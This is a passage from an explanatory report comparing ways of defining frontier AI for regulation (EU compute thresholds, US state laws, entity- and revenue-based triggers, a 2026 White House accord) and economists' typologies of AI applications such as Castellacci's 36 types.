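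The review of the threshold has taken a long time. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal Commission note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

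The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold if the class is meant to cover only the leading models, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the class is meant to cover models that can cause serious harm. France and Germany's position makes sense only if the class is meant to cover the leading models.

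The Commission also seems to see it as a class for the leading models, since it holds that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would match the American figure and free most of the models that Epoch AI counted above 10²⁵ in 2025 from the presumption. The Commission could still designate individual models below the new threshold, but it would have to justify each designation, whereas the provider now bears the burden of proof under the presumption.

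### American laws and drafts

American legislators have nearly all chosen 10²⁶ operations. As Maldonado describes them, the statutes in three states and one federal draft use much the same definition:

| Measure | Status | Compute threshold | Difference from California |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ | – |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, amended March 2026 | 10²⁶ | None in the definition after the amendments |
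| Illinois, SB 315 | Law | 10²⁶ | None in the definition |
| Great American AI Act | Bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives | 10²⁶ | None in the definition |

California's law covers foundation models above the threshold, but its strictest rules apply only to developers with high revenue. According to Huxiu, later retraining counts toward the threshold along with the original run, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. Huxiu also notes that Illinois lists development itself as a trigger, so its rules can apply earlier than the EU's, which focus on market release. But the main disclosure duties in these laws begin at deployment. Before then, oversight is only indirect, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

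New York's original definition also required a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered models distilled from frontier models. The amendments of March 2026 dropped both features to match California. Without the cost floor, the law will cover more models as compute gets cheaper. A developer now has to work out only one number for all three states. But with the distillation clause gone, none of the three definitions covers the small distilled model among the six test systems, even if that model has kept dangerous abilities.

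*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two other designs that California had considered in SB 1047, which was vetoed. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million.

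The "or" was meant to cover capable models that needed little compute, and the "and" to exclude models that were cheap to train. At first the cost floor would have made no difference, since any run that large cost more than $100 million. But suppose such a run cost $150 million in 2024 (an invented figure) and the price of compute halved every two years. After about fourteen months, an identical run would cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer cover the model.

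The capability clause would have required developers to compare their models with one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but no one outside the companies knew of such a model. Grok-3, probably the first model above that threshold, came out only in 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold but leaves the figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new statute. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of model size. Britain has no general AI statute and relies mostly on sector regulators.

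### Rules that depend on use

The EU also regulates AI by what people use it for. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A system counts as "high-risk" if it has a use on the Act's list, such as deciding who gets a job interview or a loan. It can also count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or part of one.

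These rules apply regardless of the model's size. A bank that trains a credit-scoring model on a laptop in a few minutes must still manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the system. None of these high-risk duties apply to the leading closed model when someone uses it to plan a holiday. The list of high-risk uses is fairly narrow. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission estimated when it drafted the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

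The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law of July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (full text in the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

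The rules for models and the rules for uses cover quite different parts of the six test systems:

| Test system | EU rules for models | American laws at 10²⁶ | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leader | Presumed systemic risk | Covered if above 10²⁶ | Only in a listed use or product |
| Open-weight model | Presumed systemic risk if above 10²⁵ | Covered if above 10²⁶ | Only in a listed use or product |
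| Small distilled model | General-purpose duties, probably not systemic risk | Not covered | Only in a listed use or product |
| Coding agent | Duties fall on the developer of the purchased model | Same | Probably not |
| Protein-design model | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
| Mammography reader | Not covered | Not covered | Probably, from August 2028 |

The coding agent's builder has few duties under any of these rules. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the builder would become a model provider only if it heavily modified the model it bought. But the European Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in its designation decisions, so the rise of agents could lead it to designate more of the underlying models.

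The protein-design model falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models for two reasons. It doesn't generate language or images, so it fails the Commission's simple test, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to models that already count as general-purpose.

Maldonado wants to keep rules for frontier models separate from rules for uses. Colorado, Illinois and California already have laws on automated decisions and discrimination, which apply according to how people use a system. Extending the frontier category to cover those harms would bring in many ordinary models and make it harder to focus on exceptional risks. This is a good argument as long as the other laws exist and work. For now, the EU's AI Act gives more protection against a hypothetical weapon than against an unfair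 hiring system, because its rules for uses will take effect more than two years after its rules for models.

### Costs and incentives near a threshold

Any fixed line gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company that plans a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP can cut it by 6% and avoid the EU's presumption with almost no loss of capability. A firm whose planned modification would use 35% of the original model's compute can make a similar cut. These adjustments do little harm individually, because nothing important changes at exactly 10²⁵ operations. Developers have a stronger incentive to work on methods that the compute count captures poorly, such as distillation and inference, which can make a model considerably more capable.

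The EU's rebuttal procedure weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold, because the provider of a mediocre model can contest its classification after crossing it. However, preparing evidence costs money, and the duties apply in the meantime. The expense is trivial for a large company, but a small one may find it easier to train a smaller model.

Vague definitions also cost money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that companies unsure whether a law covers them may comply unnecessarily or break it by accident. A compute threshold largely avoids both problems.

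That certainty makes a definition harder to adapt. American state legislatures have to pass an amendment to change their figures, and SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The EU made updating easier by letting the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Two years of argument over 10²⁵ suggest that officials won't necessarily use a power to update the number quickly.

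An American agency would face further obstacles. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Under its "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. If Congress passed a loose definition and left the details to an agency, companies could challenge each update in court. A statute that explicitly authorises the agency to revise a specific number would be safer, but would give the agency less room to respond to a change such as the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

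### The case for a capability-based definition

Maldonado argues that the compute thresholds have no strong technical basis and that two models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules. A developer can shrink a large model and keep much of its behaviour by distilling it, storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Maldonado wants Congress to require the moving, capability-based definition described earlier, with companies consulting on it.

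The main objection to a definition based on capabilities is that it is harder to administer, because someone has to choose, run and keep replacing the tests, and the results come only after training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a statute could describe the capabilities in general terms and an agency could specify how to measure them.

The critics are right that compute makes a poor final test, but the EU's experience supports the reply, since officials with a legal mandate to measure capability still found it easier to debate the compute threshold. EU law already defines the class by capability, and the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators. In early 2026, however, the Commission put the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks it could postpone and kept the review of the compute threshold as a priority, according to LexisNexis.

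A capability test is more practical for the small number of models near the boundary. The EU uses one when a provider contests the presumption, and the provider supplies the evidence. Strong models below 10²⁵ FLOP are harder cases because their providers don't have to notify the Commission unless it designates them. The Commission has to find those models itself, by following benchmark results and relying on its scientific panel to alert it.

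## Defining the frontier by the company that builds it

Officials who struggle to find every strong model could instead watch the few companies able to build one. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, a law covers firms with a certain feature, such as size, and governs how they behave. American banking law, for example, treats any bank with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important and subjects it to extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

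Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed the same approach for AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that frontier safety laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They put the number of such developers in the United States at five to ten.

### Why regulate the developer

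Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk depends on how a developer behaves as a whole. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Rules about the properties of models would not address these failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Testing each model alone could miss the risk of combining them.

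Their second premise is that models change too fast, and have boundaries too unclear, for laws to be based on them reliably. A law that counts training compute must specify whether to count a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that left the model no better. If models go on learning after release, all the compute used to run them might count as training. A covered model might also produce a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a stronger model with too little compute to fall under the law. Legislators can answer these questions, but each state might answer them differently.

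A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this accounting, but it would discourage developers from testing for those capabilities, since a bad result would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are, so they don't want its coverage to depend on already knowing.

Proponents of defining the frontier by company compare medicines with banking. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, which is why much of financial law applies to the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its developer has to keep defending it against new attacks.

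The two premises support different parts of the proposal. If risk depends on a firm's conduct, a law should impose duties on the whole firm, but it could still use a model to decide which firms to cover. For example, it could cover any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The case for dropping the compute threshold altogether rests on the second premise and on their expectation that the leading companies will change more slowly than the leading models.

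### A spending trigger and its duties

The sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general models counts. These are models trained on extensive and diverse data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or better, so a firm that spent $1 billion on AI for reading mammograms would not qualify. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

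Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties the law should place on developers. The lightest option they describe would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing and important internal uses of AI. A stricter law could require written plans for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

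Regulating the firm makes disclosure simpler. When a law requires a report for each new model, someone has to decide whether a retrained or combined model counts as new. A covered firm could instead report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to increase capability substantially. This would cover models that never reach the market, which the EU's AI Act handles awkwardly.

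### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 sets its scope by both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

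Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

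Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Revenue shows whether a developer can afford to comply, which training compute indicates only roughly, and gives some idea of how many customers depend on the firm. But it is weak evidence of danger, and a revenue test can treat similar developers differently. Because the test counts all of a group's revenue, a supermarket chain that trained one model above 10²⁶ operations would usually be a large frontier developer from the start. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would not qualify, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it once it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

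The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $100 million last year and earns $3 billion this year keeps its lighter duties until January. If a rich company buys a small frontier developer, their combined revenue can trigger the stricter duties even though the model has not changed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The accord in effect defines its class of companies by naming them.

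The accord described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control: internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. These duties apply to the firm and are close to the middle of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. They include the kind of outside audit that California dropped.

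In December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the audits have no completion deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House says the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

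A list of names makes clear who is covered without anyone having to estimate compute or categorize spending. But this list includes only companies that were willing to sign. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company did sign, drafted the text, which has no penalties. A new developer, or a foreign one such as DeepSeek, is not covered unless it chooses to join, however strong its models become.

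Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open whether its steps could later be written into law. Such a law would probably need a general criterion, since a statute naming six companies would go out of date as firms merged, failed or caught up.

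### Developer-level and model-level thresholds

California's governor commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues after vetoing SB 1047. It compares four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example for AI | Example from another field | When a developer can know the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Lighter injury records for firms with ten or fewer staff | Usually before training |
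| Cost | Training compute | Permits for plants that emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Estimate before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit on lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra duties for online platforms with 45 million users | After release |

Developer-level thresholds have practical advantages over model-level ones because a firm usually knows its revenue or headcount before it trains anything, and outsiders can often check the figure. Test scores come later, but they measure something much closer to the harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the threshold that matches a law's purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse.

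One argument against defining frontier AI by generic developer-level thresholds, such as company size, is that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek showed. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A size threshold could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, published three weeks later, avoids part of this criticism because it counts only spending on general AI research, which excludes a carmaker's factories and sales staff. A rich firm could still spend $1 billion on mediocre models and have to report on them even though they endanger nobody. That burden is tolerable if the firm only has to disclose information, but it would be a serious waste if the firm's duties resembled those for nuclear plants.

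Small developers are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest firms might not be enough. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own, but say they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They warn that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 similarly acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

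A fixed dollar threshold makes this problem worse over time. Suppose that a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 a year, the lowest of the estimates that Epoch AI cites. After four years, the cost of matching a model that took $1 billion of compute would be:

$1 billion ÷ (4 × 1.8⁴) ≈ $24 million

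A developer could then reproduce the model's abilities for about a fortieth of the spending that triggers the law.

### Splitting the spending

A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all stay below a $1 billion threshold, although the group spends $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as common-control tests in banking. They add that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

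SB 53 adds up the revenue of companies under common control. Its compute test has no such clause and depends on how much computing power the developer itself used. Suppose one affiliate pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another uses the same amount for reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the law's 10²⁶ threshold, but on a literal reading, which a court might well reject, neither company is a frontier developer.

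Relabelling costs is probably harder to police than splitting companies, because the firm itself initially decides whether an engineer's salary counts as AI research or product support. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that a law can fail when companies alone determine whether it covers them. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider outside verification when it recommends changes to the definitions. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

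### A rich agent builder and a small laboratory

Suppose the builder of the coding agent earns $6 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on agents. It buys its model from another company and trains none of its own. A threshold based on revenue alone would cover this firm, but California's law would not, because the firm has not trained a frontier model. Light fine-tuning would not change that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text probably wouldn't cover the firm either, because it counts only spending on developing or training models. This limit fits poorly with their argument that capability and risk increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it. Legislators could extend the definition to systems, but it might then cover banks and retailers that spend heavily on AI tools.

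Suppose a laboratory with 60 staff spends $150 million a year and earns $20 million. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that performs as well as much larger ones. The laboratory falls below both the spending trigger and California's compute threshold, and the accord would apply only if it signed. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, whatever the laboratory's size. If the laboratory trained a successor with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, California would require the short report and incident reporting, but not a safety framework, however dangerous the model was.

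If a law is meant to help governments learn about the newest capabilities, leaving out a small laboratory does little harm as long as larger companies have similar models and report on them. If the law is meant to keep dangerous models secure, the omission is serious, because a small laboratory has less money to protect its weights from theft.

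## How economists classify AI by function and use

A firm that builds coding agents on a purchased model can earn billions of dollars, but most legal definitions of frontier AI exclude it because it doesn't train models. Economists can classify such a firm more easily because their categories cover organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. Much of their work starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is different from the EU's "general-purpose AI model" despite the similar name.

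### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

A general-purpose technology is a whole technology, such as steam power or electricity, that changes much of the economy, whereas a general-purpose AI model is a single model that can do a wide range of tasks. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. A technology qualifies if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors. Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.

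A technology can meet these conditions even if every product based on it is narrow. Electricity transformed industry, even though an electric sewing machine only sews. Economists were already debating whether machine learning was a general-purpose technology before ChatGPT, when most commercial models did one job each. Developers use related techniques to build models that score credit and models that read mammograms, though a credit-scoring model can't read a mammogram.

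A model can also be general-purpose without being a general-purpose technology. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can do thousands of tasks but never lets outsiders use it. Testers at the laboratory could still confirm the model's range, but no other sector would use it or develop inventions based on it, so it would fail two of the three economic conditions.

Most recent assessments conclude that AI meets the three conditions for a general purpose technology or probably will. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) and *AI and the Economy* (2026) both treat AI as meeting all three. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is more cautious and finds "considerable potential". Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) assessed each condition in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from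 GenAI* and called the evidence suggestive.

Surveys of how widely firms use AI seem to contradict each other. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% in November 2025. The Census sample is representative, so it consists mostly of small firms, while McKinsey's overrepresents large corporations. Both figures may be roughly right for the firms they cover.

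The evidence on further inventions is harder to judge. Baily and colleagues list ChatGPT, which put a conversational interface on an existing model, along with programming assistants and AI agents. But most of these come from AI and software companies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's condition is about invention in the sectors that use the technology, so new hospital procedures or factory layouts would be stronger evidence than new products from AI companies.

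In assessing improvement, Baily and colleagues focus on getting more from the same spending. In 2007, a $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second. In 2024, a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of calculation had fallen by a factor of almost 60. By this standard, a distilled model that matches last year's leader at a tenth of the price is a clear improvement, while a record benchmark score matters less if the developer had to spend ten times as much on training to reach it.

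Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, was more doubtful. Early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow, and Bresnahan argued that AI would need further innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many sectors. AI use has spread a lot since then, which weakens the point about narrowness, but wide use alone doesn't show that users are inventing much.

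### Co-invention and complementary assets

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, used "co-invention" to mean the experiments and discoveries through which users make a technology more valuable. A company that bought a computer still had to work out which records to keep on it and which procedures to change. The seller couldn't easily do this for the company, because it required knowing the company's processes, industry and data. Co-invention cost more when the use was complex or unusual, so the same technology spread quickly in some places and slowly in others.

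These adaptation costs can matter more than the price of the technology. Suppose a hypothetical AI application would be worth $800,000 to a firm, the licence costs $100,000, and adapting the firm's work to it costs $900,000. The firm would lose $200,000, or $100,000 if the licence were free. A stronger model would help only if it made the application more valuable or the adaptation cheaper. It might make adaptation cheaper by, for instance, reading messy records that staff would otherwise have to clean up.

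Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, separate incremental co-invention, which accounts for most co-invention and is common across regions and industries, from novel co-invention, which rarely succeeds but creates the most value in total. They classified 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps from 2013, according to *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research. The pattern may well hold for AI, but the data are about an earlier technology. The sample also leaves out most failures because it covers only leading sites and apps, so it probably understates how risky novel co-invention is.

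Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, add that adoption depends on benefits as well as costs, and that each general-purpose technology has its own benefit. Steam provided a new source of power, for example, and the internet made communication easier. To predict which firms will adopt a technology, economists need to know which would benefit most from it and which can adapt most cheaply.

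Users also need things that the seller of an AI system doesn't supply, which economists call complementary assets. These include specialist staff, data and computing infrastructure, and managers who can redesign how people work. Differences in these assets might explain why only one of two rival firms profits from the same assistant bought at the same price. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) similarly argue in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* that access to AI alone doesn't create a lasting advantage, because a company's rivals, customers and suppliers can often get much the same capabilities.

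So the value comes partly from the user, but good data and good managers don't help if the model can't do the task. Building these assets takes time. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that a new general-purpose technology may at first coincide with weak productivity figures, because firms have to reorganise before they see gains.

### The application as the unit

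Most economic studies of AI in business measure whether a firm uses it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that the firm is the wrong unit of analysis. One firm may have bought an assistant for drafting emails, built its own fraud detector and put a standard vision system to a use that nobody in its industry had tried. A survey that records one "yes" for this firm combines three very different uses. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In one American comparison, 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in any business function.

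Castellacci instead classifies each application separately. When one company sells a system and another uses it, they have two separate applications.

Castellacci reviewed 44 recent firm-level studies to show what existing research leaves out. Thirty-five looked at AI adoption and nine at AI invention. None recorded whether an application was new to its market or only new to the firm, and none covered co-invention. Seventeen gave some indication of whether firms bought or built their AI, but only six compared the two. Thirteen recorded the type of AI, and only four what it was used for.

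Much of this is due to the data researchers use. Patents identify only firms that develop AI, and one vendor's sales records identify only firms that buy it. Official surveys of technology use can cover both, but they don't record whether an application is new to the market.

### Four types of application

The typology starts with two questions: whether the organisation buys the AI or builds it, and whether the application is new to the market or only to the organisation. The answers give four types, which Castellacci illustrates with documented cases:

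| Type | AI bought or built | Application new to | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Bought | The organisation only | A bureau of the US Interior Department uses GitHub Copilot to write and maintain software |
| Co-invention | Bought | The market | PepsiCo uses 3D vision for high-precision quality control in its factories |
| Internalisation | Built | The organisation only | The US Securities and Exchange Commission built an assistant to search its own technical documents |
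| AI innovation | Built | The market | Tech Mahindra built language models for Hindi and Bahasa |

Internalisation is Castellacci's own addition. An organisation might build a system it could have bought because its data must stay in-house, or because it wants to develop its own skills. The US Social Security Administration built one system that identifies claims likely to succeed so that staff can decide them sooner, and bought another that does the same for new applications.

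The distinction between buying and building is unclear when an organisation assembles a system from free components. Natural England, a British government agency, trained standard open-source models on its own aerial photographs to map drainage in peatland, and Castellacci counts this as bought. The American immigration service assembled a photo checker from open-source parts, partly trained on its own material. Castellacci counts this as built because the immigration service runs the resulting system, while Natural England used its models to produce a map. The rule is reasonable, but another researcher could easily have classified either case differently.

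### Objectives, technologies and the 36 types

Castellacci also classifies applications by their objective. An application with an efficiency objective cuts costs or improves internal decisions, and tends to change how an organisation works. One with a market objective serves customers, or citizens if the organisation is a public agency, and tends to produce new products or services. One with a search objective helps people find new knowledge, such as a drug candidate, so its benefits come through later innovation. Baily and colleagues think generative AI may raise productivity for a long time, partly because it lowers the cost of research.

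The last dimension is the type of technology, which largely determines the complementary assets an organisation needs:

- Analytical AI predicts, classifies and scores, usually from structured data such as sales records. It requires clean data and people who know how to prepare and interpret them.
- Perceptual AI interprets images, video, sound and sensor readings. It requires cameras or sensors, and engineers to fit them into a working operation.
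- Generative AI produces language, code, images and other content. It is easy to buy, but managers have to redesign work around it.

Combining the four types, three objectives and three technologies gives 36 kinds of application. Suppose a salmon farm is the first to use off-the-shelf computer vision to count sea lice in underwater video. This is perceptual co-invention for efficiency. The farm needs cameras, knowledge of fish and a new daily routine, but not a team of AI researchers.

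Castellacci expects most applications to be bought, established and aimed at efficiency, because the alternatives bring higher costs and more difficulties. Three inventories of real cases partly fit this expectation, since efficiency is the most common objective in the two that are large enough to count. But none of the three records novelty, so they provide no measure of how common co-invention is. The cases also come from public agencies and from a World Economic Forum collection chosen for its successes. With some effort, Castellacci found an example for each of the 36 types, although the example of perceptual AI innovation for search may only have adapted an existing model.

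An application can also change type without anyone altering it. A co-invention becomes ordinary adoption when competitors copy it. When suppliers start selling something that a firm previously had to build, the firm may as well buy it. Castellacci therefore expects firms to drift back towards adoption unless they keep finding new uses, though this part of the theory is explicitly conjecture.

The same reasoning extends to whole economies. If *nᵢ* is the number of applications of type *i* in a country and *eᵢ* is the average effect of that type, the total effect is:

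E = n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + … + n₃₆e₃₆

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI applications, and that each adoption has an effect of 1 and each co-invention an effect of 5. The first country has 900 adoptions and 100 co-inventions, for a total effect of 900 + 500 = 1,400. The second has 600 adoptions and 400 co-inventions, for a total effect of 600 + 2,000 = 2,600. A survey of AI use might still find no difference between them.

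Castellacci goes further and suggests that novelty determines whether there is any effect, because adoption only reproduces what is already standard. This seems too strong. When every law firm buys the same contract-review tool, none gains an advantage over the others, but they may all review contracts with less labour, which benefits the economy.

### A bought assistant and KPMG's archive

In 2025, the consultancy KPMG gave its records of moving clients between systems to an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software. The records included 200,000 pages of internal documents. Much of the work was deciding which of about three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved around 90 minutes a day. Castellacci uses the case to show that "adoption" and "innovation" are poor descriptions of what firms do, but does not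 assign it to one of the 36 types.

Three of the four dimensions are fairly easy to classify. KPMG bought the assistant, which SAP also offers to KPMG's competitors. The assistant is generative AI. The objective is efficiency, since the reported gains are fewer errors and less time spent. KPMG would also have a market objective if it sold clients a new service based on the assistant.

Novelty is harder to judge. The application was co-invention if no other consultancy had used an assistant this way, and adoption if several already had, even though KPMG's archive was unique. It was probably co-invention, but the published description isn't enough to be certain.

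The distinction between application and adoption may matter less than the typology implies. If competitors copied KPMG's idea, its application would become adoption, but KPMG would still have an archive that no competitor could buy. Such complementary assets can keep an application valuable after it is no longer new.

The classification also doesn't require knowing which model the assistant runs on. SAP could replace that model with one a year older or newer, and the application would keep its place among the 36.

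### Whether agents are a separate kind of AI

Castellacci does not treat AI agents as a separate type, arguing that agency is a way of deploying AI rather than a technology. Any of the three technologies could act over several steps and use tools. The documented cases give this some support. Castellacci classes a Japanese hospital group's agents for allocating beds as generative, but classes agentic chip-design software, which uses reinforcement learning, as analytical.

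Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, reach a similar view from the software industry. They call agentic AI a "software delivery mechanism" that puts an application to work on several connected steps of a company's business, and compare it to renting software over the internet. They also show how much definitions of an agent vary. In a standard computer science textbook, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve goals, while in law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf. Researchers at OpenAI treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, depending on how well a system can pursue complex goals with little supervision, which makes it hard to list agentic AI as a separate technology.

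The case against Castellacci's choice is that the typology separates technologies largely because they need different complementary assets, and agents need some that other systems don't. A programmer can read and reject a line of code that GitHub Copilot suggests. An agent that edits files and runs tests by itself needs limits on what it can access, a record of what it did and a way to check the result. Yet under the typology, a firm that bought either one for routine programming would have the same type of application, generative adoption for efficiency.

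The need for checking grows quickly with the length of a task. Benthall and Clark give the example of an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of getting every step right is about 66% over four steps (0.9⁴) and 12% over twenty. An agent with 99% accuracy would complete all twenty 82% of the time. So a small difference in accuracy between models can matter much more in an agent than in a chatbot, unless the firm has good ways to catch mistakes.

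*The Agentic Economy* offers a broader reason to treat agents separately: AI can help prepare, carry out, monitor and verify economic actions as well as make people more productive. For example, a purchasing agent that chooses a supplier and places the order has a different economic role from a forecast that a manager reads before ordering, even if both use the same model.

Castellacci also argues that agents are too new and too poorly documented to have their own category. This is less convincing, because the American government's register of AI uses already has a category for agents. Castellacci left the records in that category out of the technology counts because they don't correspond to a single type.

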